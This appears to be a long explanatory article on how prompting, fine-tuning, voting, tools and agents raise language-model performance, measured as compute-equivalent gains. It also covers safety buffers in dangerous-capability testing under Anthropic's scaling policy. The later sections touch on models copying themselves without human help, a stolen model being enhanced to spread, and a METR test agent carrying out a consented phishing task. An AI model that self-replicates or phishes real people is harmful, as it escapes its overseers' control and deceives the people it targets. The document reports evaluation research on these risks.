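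Averaging many estimates reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it works less well against errors that all point in the same direction. Researchers tend to test a new technique where it works well, and they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison if their technique beats it. Where several pairs of models gave different CEGs on the same benchmark, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest. These choices all push the estimates up, and averaging does not correct for that. But many of the figures are lower bounds, so the true values may be higher. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need controlled experiments with well-trained models from a single family and benchmarks chosen in advance, as Davidson and colleagues recommended.

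## Which techniques gave the largest gains, and do the figures hold up?

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and several had one above 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Inference took between the usual amount of compute and about 100 times as much. The techniques with the largest gains tended to need more compute, either in fine-tuning or in use.

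The table gives the survey's estimates for the main experiments. The costs cover compute only.

| Technique | CEG | One-time cost (share of pretraining) | Inference cost (multiple of usual) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on several tests | none | up to 10 |
| Majority vote over 40 answers | no separate estimate | none | 40 |
| Minerva: further training on scientific papers | about 5 on easier tests, above 67 on harder ones | 10% | 1 |
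| Minerva with majority vote | above 6 on easier tests, above 2,000 on harder ones | 10% | above 16 or above 64 |
| InstructGPT: training on human demonstrations and preferences | above 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | 1 |
| Toolformer: training to use five tools | from 1 (no gain) to above 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: training to use a web browser | above 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
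| Tree of Thoughts: search through partial solutions | too little data | none | 100 |
| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | above 10 | none | 80 |
| Training on self-written, machine-checked puzzles | above 22 | 0.04% | 1 |

When a small model with an enhancement beats a large model without it, the result is hard to dismiss, even if the exact ratio is debatable. The figures in the thousands are much less reliable because they rest on extrapolation.

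### Chain of thought

Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved problems with the reasoning spelled out, and put the same eight before every question on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. For comparison, they used solved problems that gave only the answers. On GSM8K, adding the reasoning raised the largest PaLM model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%. The previous record was 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. On problems that need only one step, the model scored 94.1% with either prompt.

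Most of the improvement came from getting the model to reason in writing, and the examples added less. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 eight solved problems without reasoning, it scored 15.6% on GSM8K, about five points more than with no examples. With reasoning included in the eight examples, it scored 48.7%, only eight points more than with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and no examples. Their step-by-step method calls the model twice, once to write the reasoning and once to state the answer, and the survey gives no separate CEG for it.

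The CEG of 9 comes from Wei and colleagues' experiments with PaLM. On some tests, the 62-billion-parameter model did better with a chain of thought than the 540-billion-parameter model did without one. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute is 540 / 62, or about 9. That number depends on which model sizes Google built, so it is a good estimate of the CEG only if the two models' scores were close. The CEG could be far higher if the smaller model scored well above the larger one.

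Wei and colleagues' published scores show how much this matters. The last column below applies the previous section's straight-line assumption to the two PaLM models, so it has the same weakness as any line drawn through two points.

| Test | 62 billion, no reasoning | 62 billion, chain of thought | 540 billion, no reasoning | CEG on a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence about sport plausible?) | 72.1 | 93.6 | 80.5 | about 250 |
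| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | about 200 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic word problems) | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | about 10 |
| StrategyQA (questions with hidden steps) | 58.4 | 63.4 | 68.6 | about 3 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 1.7 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | 1.6 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | 0.9 |

Chain-of-thought prompting on the same model gives a CEG of 250 on one test and slightly lowers the score on another. The gains differ even among the four sets of arithmetic problems. Any single CEG for chain of thought therefore depends heavily on which test is chosen, and "about 9" is neither a typical value nor an upper limit.

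The survey's highest CEG for chain of thought, above 67, has an even weaker basis. It comes from a task of joining the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The smallest PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, got about 18% right with a chain of thought, while the largest got 7.6% without one. The smallest model still got most answers wrong, but the CEG is high because extra size barely helped with this task without a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues call it a toy task, since the examples in the prompt already contain the whole procedure.

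Davidson and colleagues suspected that PaLM had inflated their estimate, and in an appendix they recalculated it using data from a 2023 paper by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, which tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Lanham's team had measured accuracy on eight datasets with and without chain of thought, for several sizes of model. On seven of the eight, the CEG ranged from 1.2 (for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge) to 2 (for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description). The method did not work on the eighth, Aqua.

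Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. One is that Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text, which made it easier to beat. By the rule of thumb they use, a model with that much compute should have been trained on about 3.2 trillion tokens, but it was trained on 780 billion, roughly a quarter. The 62-billion-parameter model was trained on almost three-quarters of its ideal amount. Lanham's models were newer, and their developers had probably avoided this mistake.

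The other reason is that Lanham's tasks were less mathematical. The PaLM scores suggest this matters a great deal. On CSQA, the same undertrained models that produced the figure of 9 give a CEG of only 1.6, well within the range of the recalculation. Poor training affects every row of the table, so most of the spread must come from the tasks.

The lower figures also have problems. They come from a line between two model sizes, 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, and they measure the benefit at the smaller size, which may be too small for chain of thought to help much. On Aqua, chain of thought raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than 10 points. But on the other seven datasets, Davidson and colleagues saw no noticeable increase in the benefit between the two sizes, so using a larger model would probably not have raised the original estimate there.

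A CEG also depends partly on the skill and patience of whoever wrote the prompt. When three of Wei's co-authors each wrote their own chains of thought for the coin-flip problems, LaMDA's score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%. For another task, reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to find a chain of thought that worked, and a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. A survey that included only the first two attempts would have recorded no gain.

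### Voting on the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) reduced this risk by having the model solve each problem many times (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*). Normally, a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so it gives the same solution every time. Wang and colleagues added some randomness, collected 40 solutions for each problem, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer.

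One problem asks how far apart two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip, with the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Asked once in the ordinary way, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its random attempts reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer when they are correct, while mistakes tend to produce different answers.

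Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of Codex, an OpenAI model trained for programming, from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weak models gained less. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. The technique needs no training, verifier or human labels. It multiplies inference compute by 40, but Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 solutions usually give most of the gain.

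Voting helped much more than picking the solution that a model rated most probable. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM assigned nearly the same probability, adjusted for length, to all of its solutions, right or wrong. But when the model produced many solutions to a problem, the share that agreed on an answer was a good guide to whether the answer was correct.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of the CEG that the survey does not supply. With chain of thought, the three sizes of PaLM scored 4.1%, 29.9% and 56.9% on GSM8K, which is very close to a straight line. Going from the smallest to the largest takes about 67 times the compute and adds 52.8 points. Voting adds 17.9 points, so:

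CEG = 67^(17.9/52.8) ≈ 4

This is a modest gain for 40 times the inference compute, and estimating it requires extending the line beyond the largest model. The CEG also depends on how quickly the baseline improves with scale. Without chain of thought, PaLM's score rises only from 4.9% to 17.9% across the same three sizes, so a technique that added 17.9 points to those scores would have a CEG above 300. Chain of thought increased the benefit of extra training compute on this test, so every later improvement looks smaller when expressed in compute.

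### Minerva's million-fold gain

The largest figures in the survey are for Minerva, a mathematical version of PaLM. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made it by training the general model further on technical content. Minerva correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other subjects without any tools.

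According to Davidson and colleagues, the main innovation was in how the researchers prepared the text. Standard cleaning often strips out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues kept them in 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. The extra training ran on 1,024 chips for 29 days and used about 10% as much compute as pretraining, by far the largest one-time compute requirement in the table.

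The 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH and on OCWCourses, a set of university-level science problems, which gives a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 67. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the same PaLM model on GSM8K and the scientific parts of MMLU, so the CEG on those benchmarks is below 9.

Davidson and colleagues then fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores to get exact values instead of bounds:

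| | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Further training and voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 12 |

They say that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suggest that the straight line fails to capture how scores rise with compute. For example, voting multiplies the CEG by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K, but it cannot be 600 times as powerful on one mathematics test as on another. The more likely explanation is that PaLM's scores on MATH barely improved with size, which inflates any CEG. The line probably bends upwards for large models, which would make the true figure much lower.

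This objection does not affect the bound of 67, which does not depend on a fitted line. But the bound is weak evidence that PaLM already had unused mathematical ability, because Minerva was trained on a great many scientific papers with their formulas intact, and some of what it gained was presumably new knowledge. The comparison model would have used 67 times the compute on general text, most of which has nothing to do with mathematics. The result is therefore good evidence that a small amount of the right data can help a model more than a large amount of ordinary data.

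### Training on preferences and on checked answers

InstructGPT has the highest lower bound in the survey. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced it, describes a family of models that differ from GPT-3 only in their fine-tuning on human data. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples of people carrying out instructions, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Together, the two stages used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining.

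Human judges then compared the outputs of different models. Davidson and colleagues found that the first stage raised the judges' approval more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and that the second stage raised it further, by more than a 130-fold increase did. They multiplied the two figures to get 3,900. The largest GPT-3 model in the comparison was about 130 times the size of the smallest, so the product is valid only if further increases in size would have kept helping at the same rate. Elsewhere in the survey, they warn that the combined CEG of several enhancements is probably well below the product of the separate CEGs.

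The choice of test is a bigger problem. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce outputs that people prefer, and the test measured how often people preferred its outputs. Davidson and colleagues call the figure too optimistic for this reason. The CEG is high largely because more pretraining does little to make a model carry out requests.

On other language tests, InstructGPT showed little or no improvement over GPT-3. The three main exceptions were two summarising tests and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. On these, the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, and the CEG is above 130. The skills tested are useful, but they are close to what the human raters had been rewarding.

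Programming offers a cleaner signal than human approval, because a computer can check whether a program works. Patrick Haluptzok and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of small public models, in the 2022 experiment in which models wrote their own puzzles. Davidson and colleagues report that fine-tuning the smallest model on a million such examples raised its score more than switching to the largest model did, though the largest had taken 22 times as much compute to train. The score was the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

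The models had received no earlier fine-tuning for programming, so almost any relevant practice might have helped. A second experiment partly addressed this objection by training a small model on a larger model's solutions, with or without checking that they worked. The small model scored 7.5% before training, 21.5% after training on unchecked solutions and 38.2% after training on checked ones, so more than half of the gain came from the checking. However, because the solutions came from a stronger model, the small model may have learned new things from them.

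### Tools and search

Toolformer has about 6 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train. With its tools, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On question answering, it beat OPT, a Meta model trained with 7 times as much compute as Toolformer. Toolformer showed no significant improvement at translation, although one of its five tools was a translation system. The comparison with GPT-3 also slightly favors one of the models, though it is unclear which, because they come from different families and were trained on different text.

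WebGPT is GPT-3 with a web browser. OpenAI recorded people using the browser to answer questions and fine-tuned the model on 6,209 of these demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues based the CEG of 13 on the finding that eight times as many demonstrations improved the model more than an increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters did. This measures the value of more browsing demonstrations, not the value of having a browser.

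A second, more relevant estimate covers the browser combined with answer selection. OpenAI had the model write several answers and submit the one that a separately trained model rated highest. With both techniques, a model with 760 million parameters improved more on TruthfulQA than it would have by growing to 175 billion. The CEG is above 220, but this figure doesn't show how much the browser contributed.

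Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, is a search method in which the model proposes several possible next steps, judges how promising each one looks, and continues from the best. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24, as in (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). According to Davidson and colleagues, the method did much better than chain of thought or voting on this game, on small crosswords and on a creative writing task. In the Game of 24, it examined about 70 partial solutions and called the model four times for each, so they estimate that it used more than 100 times as much computation as a single chain of thought. They had too little data to calculate a CEG, and they note that the tasks were simple compared with real programming.

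LATS, also from 2023, adds the ability to act, so a model can run its code, reflect on its failures and choose which approach to pursue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues relied on outside estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much as GPT-3.5, which gives the CEG of 10. The LATS agent used about 80 times the usual inference compute and could test its programs before submitting them, which GPT-4 could not do.

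They also calculated a CEG of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. LATS scored 71, against 32 for an earlier agent. Another paper had reported a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they assumed that every further 15 points would take another tenfold increase in compute. On that assumption, the 39-point gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table.

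### Which gains were general

Nearly all the scores behind these figures come from researchers testing their own techniques. Wei and colleagues say their main chart, which covers GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS, summarises their strongest results. The scores for ASDiv, where the largest PaLM gained only 1.8 points, are in an appendix. Lanham's team was studying chain of thought and had no new prompt to promote. This probably helps explain why the lowest estimates come from their data, although the tasks and models differed too.

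A technique's average gain on its best benchmarks is a poor guide to how much it improves a model overall. Adding solved examples to the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, but only about 2 on two other benchmarks. A system that looks up similar passages while it predicts text has a CEG of 43 on one collection of text and almost no effect on two others.

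Davidson and colleagues classify chain of thought, voting and agents as fairly general, and most of the other techniques as narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. They add that a narrow technique can often be adapted to a new field, for instance by training a verifier on instructions for biological experiments. Each model that uses such a technique needs new data and training for each field, whereas a prompt or a vote works immediately on any suitable task.

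Voting seems to be the most general technique for tasks with a definite answer. Wang and colleagues tested it on language tasks where chain of thought alone lowers accuracy. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with ordinary prompting, 81.0% with a chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over many chains. Voting doesn't work directly for essays or business plans, because 40 of them will almost never be identical and so there are no matching answers to count. Wang and colleagues thought that voting could extend to such work given a good way to measure whether two pieces of text agree.

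## How much further were the gains expected to go?

Benchmark results show how much a technique improved a particular model, but not how much more could be gained. Between July 2023 and March 2024, several researchers tried to estimate the remaining gains by asking how much training compute could be replaced by more inference compute, which techniques still had room to improve, and how fast the combined gain was growing.

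### Inference compute in place of training compute

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, looked for ways to keep a model's performance constant while using less compute for training and more for each answer. They estimated the following tradeoffs for models such as GPT-4.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
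| --- | --- | --- |
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that take several steps of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failed attempts do no harm | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check solutions. They did not expect many economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

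The clearest example is AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving competitive programming problems. It writes a large number of candidate programs, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits ten of the rest, solving the problem if any of them is correct. Davidson and colleagues report that a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model had taken over 100 times as much compute to train.

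The small model's million candidates took about 33 times as much inference compute as the large model's thousand, assuming the programs were equally long, because the small model needs only about a thirtieth as much compute per candidate. However, the comparison favors the small model, since the large one could also have written a million candidates and would probably have solved more problems with them.

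Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to AlphaCode's results at several model sizes and found a less favorable tradeoff between inference and training compute. With ten submissions per problem, using about 28 times the inference compute could replace at most about ten times the training compute. Beyond that, generating more candidates stopped helping because the system did not always pick the right ones to submit.

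When submissions are unlimited, the relevant score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. More samples can't lower this score, and the fitted curves suggested that a million times the inference compute could replace 1,000 times the training compute or more. But the researchers had to extend the curves over twice the range of the data to get this estimate, and said they had low confidence in it. On an easier set of mathematics problems, Minerva's pass@k eventually stopped improving with more samples.

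They found another limit in the board game Hex, using versions of AlphaZero, a program that searches through possible moves before it plays. Among weak players, about 40 times as much search made up for a tenfold cut in training. Among strong ones, about 13 times as much search made up for a 40-fold cut. Close to perfect play, search and training could no longer replace each other, because a player needed a minimum amount of both to reach that level.

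In Hex, the savings from search combined almost fully with those from a better choice of network size. Villalobos and Atkinson thought this was a special case, since techniques that work in the same way, such as tree search and repeated sampling, are likely to reduce each other's benefit. They expected combined techniques to match at most a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute, except on tasks where answers are easy to check. New techniques similar to the known ones, they thought, would raise that limit to no more than 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

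They gave no exchange rate for chain of thought because they had found little data on how its benefit grows with inference compute, and they regarded it as a technique that people either use or don't. Their curves therefore don't cover training a model to reason for longer, as OpenAI did with o1. The ordinary exchange rate may still apply to such models. In MIRI's later analysis, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one matched it on difficult science questions by using about 14 times as many tokens.

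### Who could afford the extra inference

Even at an exchange rate of 100 to 1 in inference compute, answering a few questions takes far less compute than more training. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training GPT-3 took as much compute as generating about a trillion tokens. Generating a million answers of 1,000 tokens each to one question would take a billion tokens, or 0.1% of that. This is easily practical for one important question, but a thousand such questions would take as much compute as the training run.

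Villalobos and Atkinson imagined a popular product with 300 million users who each send one query a day and get 1,000 tokens back. Serving them for a year would take about ten times as much compute as training a model of GPT-3's size on the ideal amount of text. They therefore expected companies to sell models that used little inference compute, while much more capable versions of the same models remained too expensive to offer widely.

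Some researchers thought that extra compute at inference could sometimes improve performance as much as using 100 times the training compute, which is roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On some tasks, GPT-4 could then perform as well as a model larger than any that existed at the time. Safety researchers could use this to see what later models would be able to do, and AI companies could use it to speed up their own research.

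### Where there was still room

Davidson and colleagues expected enhancements to keep improving models. They thought that minor changes alone might make GPT-4 or Meta's public model Llama 2 significantly more capable in some areas. They did not say by how much or by when.

They thought some techniques might be "one time gains". Taking a majority vote and picking the answer that a verifier rates highest are obvious ways to choose among many answers, and once everyone uses them, there may not be a much better way. They saw more room for improvement in tool use, because models could learn to use more tools and get more practice with them. They also expected further improvements to prompts and agents, and better methods for producing fine-tuning data, especially as models became better at writing it.

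Their own survey partly contradicts the point about choosing among answers. Process supervision is a better way to choose, with an estimated eightfold gain over an ordinary verifier. Voting may have little room for improvement, but verifiers can improve as long as researchers find better ways to train them.

Davidson and colleagues expected progress to continue for two main reasons. New enhancements had often built on earlier ones or replaced them, as process supervision did. Larger models also tended to benefit more, so each new generation might make further techniques usable. Gains of this second kind would depend on expensive training runs, and they give less reason to expect improvements to existing models.

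They had too few studies to measure how quickly returns diminish when enhancements are combined. AlphaCode offers a small example. Its developers added six improvements one after another to a version with a billion parameters, with 1,000 candidates per problem:

| Improvements so far | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.7% |
| First | 6.6% |
| First two | 7.7% |
| First three | 6.8% |
| First four | 10.6% |
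| First five | 12.4% |
| All six | 12.2% |

The fourth and fifth improvements, which both changed how the model learned from its fine-tuning data, together added 5.6 points. The other four had almost no effect overall, though these small differences may be due to chance, and adding the improvements in a different order might have given different results. With all six, the 300-million-parameter version scored 7.5% and beat the unimproved billion-parameter version, which had taken about six times as much compute to train. Assuming that every improvement would help as much as the best one would have greatly overestimated the total gain.

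### Ten times a year

Davidson and colleagues suggested that future researchers track how the best compute-equivalent gain (CEG) rises over time. Lifland and colleagues attempted this in their March 2024 draft.

They first combined the techniques within each of the five categories. If two techniques overlap, the product of their CEGs is too high, so they raised the smaller CEG to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 means that the second technique adds nothing, and a power of 1 means that it keeps its full effect. For prompting, they gave solved examples a CEG of 26 and chain of thought a CEG of 3, and guessed a power of 0.5:

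26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45

They then combined the five category totals in a similar way. They sorted the totals from highest to lowest, left the highest unchanged, and raised the others to the powers 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.1296. Each power is 0.6 times the one before. The final totals in their table are 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Putting these into the formula gives:

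169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.1296 ≈ 45,000

Multiplying the five totals without any powers would give about 860 million. The assumption about overlap therefore reduces the answer by a factor of about 19,000, far more than any single technique in the table contributes.

Lifland and colleagues estimated how the total had grown since 2020 by using only the techniques available at each date. The best-fitting line rose by one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, per year. They repeated the calculation with other values in place of 0.6. The growth rates in the table below are theirs, and the combined gains come from applying their formula to the same five totals.

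| Value used | Growth in orders of magnitude per year | Growth factor per year | Combined gain by late 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 4 | about 1,200 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 6 | about 5,700 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 | about 45,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 40 | about 2.4 million |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values defensible. They chose 0.6 by weighing arguments on each side and checking whether a few combinations looked about right. Their main evidence for a high value came from HotpotQA, where they estimated a CEG of about 400 for the LATS agent, 4 for an earlier agent called ReAct and 1,850 for the two together. The combined figure was slightly more than the product of the separate ones, even though they had assumed that LATS simply replaced ReAct.

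This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three estimates again assume that a 15-point gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. On that assumption, whenever the gains in points from two techniques add up, their combined CEG equals the product of their separate CEGs. The result therefore shows only that the points added up on one test.

### How far to trust the growth rate

Lifland and colleagues warned that the draft contained "a lot of (not always well-justified) guess-work" and asked readers not to take the growth rate too seriously. Most of the compute-equivalent gains in their table also include guessed corrections for an average task.

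The table also seems to contain a mistake. The total for data enhancements starts at 30 with InstructGPT and rises to 134 when the models' self-written puzzles are added, but Lifland and colleagues gave the puzzles a power of 0, so the total should have stayed at 30. The 134 may be left over from an earlier estimate. With the total at 30, the final figure for data would be about 38 instead of 169, and the combined gain would be about 19,000 instead of 45,000. This would lower the growth rate only slightly, because a factor of two or three is small in a trend that covers more than three orders of magnitude.

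A more serious problem is that the later techniques often used more compute. If researchers spend more compute on each answer every year, the CEG rises even if their methods get no better. Lifland and colleagues thought this inflated their estimate, perhaps by a lot in some cases. They had also missed many enhancements, or could not assign them a CEG, which lowered the estimate. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but gave no calculation.

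The published results also came from a series of different models, whereas Lifland and colleagues wanted to know what would happen to one model over time. As better models came out, researchers probably looked for techniques that suited them, so the gains for an older model could shrink without the trend showing it.

Lifland and colleagues thought that on some tasks, enhancements could improve an old model only up to a ceiling. They considered it practically impossible to find enhancements that would make GPT-2, released in 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, so they concluded that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for GPT-2 on this task must stay below 10,000.

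The combined gain of 45,000 already exceeds that limit. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the combined gain is for an average task and no particular model. But they show that nobody could expect the full gain from applying every technique in the table to GPT-2. The field may progress by a factor of ten a year for a while, but a single model can't keep improving at that rate indefinitely.

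### Safety margins

Later enhancements could make the results of tests for dangerous abilities out of date. So Davidson and colleagues recommended testing models with the best available enhancements and adding a "safety buffer", which means taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. They thought a smaller buffer might be enough if developers monitored how people used their models and could block risky enhancements.

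They gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as an example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out safety levels with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. This included models that met either condition only after further fine-tuning, scaffolding, tool use or prompting, as long as this extra work cost less than 1% of what the model's training had cost.

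Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that, like the CEG, expresses better techniques as an equivalent increase in training compute. It also promised to test every three months for gains from fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. It chose six mainly because a margin larger than the fourfold interval between tests would let training continue during testing without crossing the threshold.

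Lifland and colleagues' growth rate, published six months later, gives a rough idea of how long such a margin might last. Enhancements growing tenfold a year would use up a factor of six in about nine months. This would take almost 16 months at the lowest rate Lifland and colleagues gave, and about six at the highest. On these figures, tests every three months look adequate unless a model passes the warning level just after one test and grows fourfold before the next. Only a factor of 1.5 would then remain, and enhancements growing tenfold a year would use that up in about two months.

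Repeated testing helps only while the developer still controls the model. Anthropic found it hard to estimate how large later improvements might be, so it acknowledged a small risk that a stolen ASL-3 model could be improved enough to survive and spread by itself. It therefore promised to have strong protection against theft in place before it trained such a model. It also said higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to allow for progress in post-training techniques.

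The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 relies more on written arguments about risk. Under it, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and writes a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

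## Did prompts and scaffolds keep their value as models improved?

Safety margins for later enhancements make sense only if people keep finding techniques that improve a trained model. Sceptics thought that pretraining sets the limit on what a model can do, and that these techniques bring gains that are small, confined to a few tasks, or soon made redundant by the next model.

### Copying a stronger model

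In early 2023, several groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT at little cost by fine-tuning a small public model on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA model on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. The answers covered a wide range of subjects and came mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

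About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better. But on automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

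| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT raised the share of its answers with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, matching ChatGPT's. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject easily mistook this confidence for accuracy. This is also a reason to be wary of InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3,900, which comes entirely from human ratings.

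Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve public models was to build better base models. But the last row of the table shows that a small amount of well-chosen data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Six thousand examples can't contain many of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned mostly how to give the short factual answers the test required. The researchers thought that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has, which is close to what believers in latent capability had been arguing. The disagreement is over how much knowledge there is to extract, and models of this size seem not to have had enough to match ChatGPT.

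### Asking a model to check its work

Another proposed enhancement was to have a model review its own answer and try again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted models for an answer, then for a critique of that answer, and then for a new answer in light of the critique.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
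| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing made the answers worse because the models could not reliably tell which answers were correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so small differences may be due to chance, but nearly all the changes were in the same direction.

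Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction because their programs used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. With the answer key, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The key helps even more on a multiple-choice test, because learning that an answer is wrong eliminates one of the options.

Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which three copies of a model debate a problem. After two rounds and nine answers in total, the copies scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a simple majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%. On another task, writing text that includes a given set of words, self-correction had only been making up for a poor prompt. It raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but when the researchers put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with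 it.

That last result supports both sides, since it suggests that some complicated techniques were overrated but also that better wording could add almost 29 points at no extra cost. The finding that self-correction fails also applies only when nothing outside the model checks the answer. A scaffold that runs a program and returns the error message provides such a check. Developers also later trained reasoning models to correct some of their own mistakes.

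### Agents built on GPT-4

In 2023, the testing team ARC Evals, now called METR, used scaffolds to build three agents on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 practical tasks (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). The easiest task was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to fine-tune a language model to handle longer texts.

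The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on others. In one test, an agent had to obtain a student's university password with a phishing email. (The student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human help, but it researched a different person with the same name and based its email on what it found. In general, the agents made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. Other agents of the time had similar trouble. According to the 2023 survey *Evaluating Large Language Models*, the best GPT-4 agent completed 10.59% of the tasks in WebArena, a test that uses working websites.

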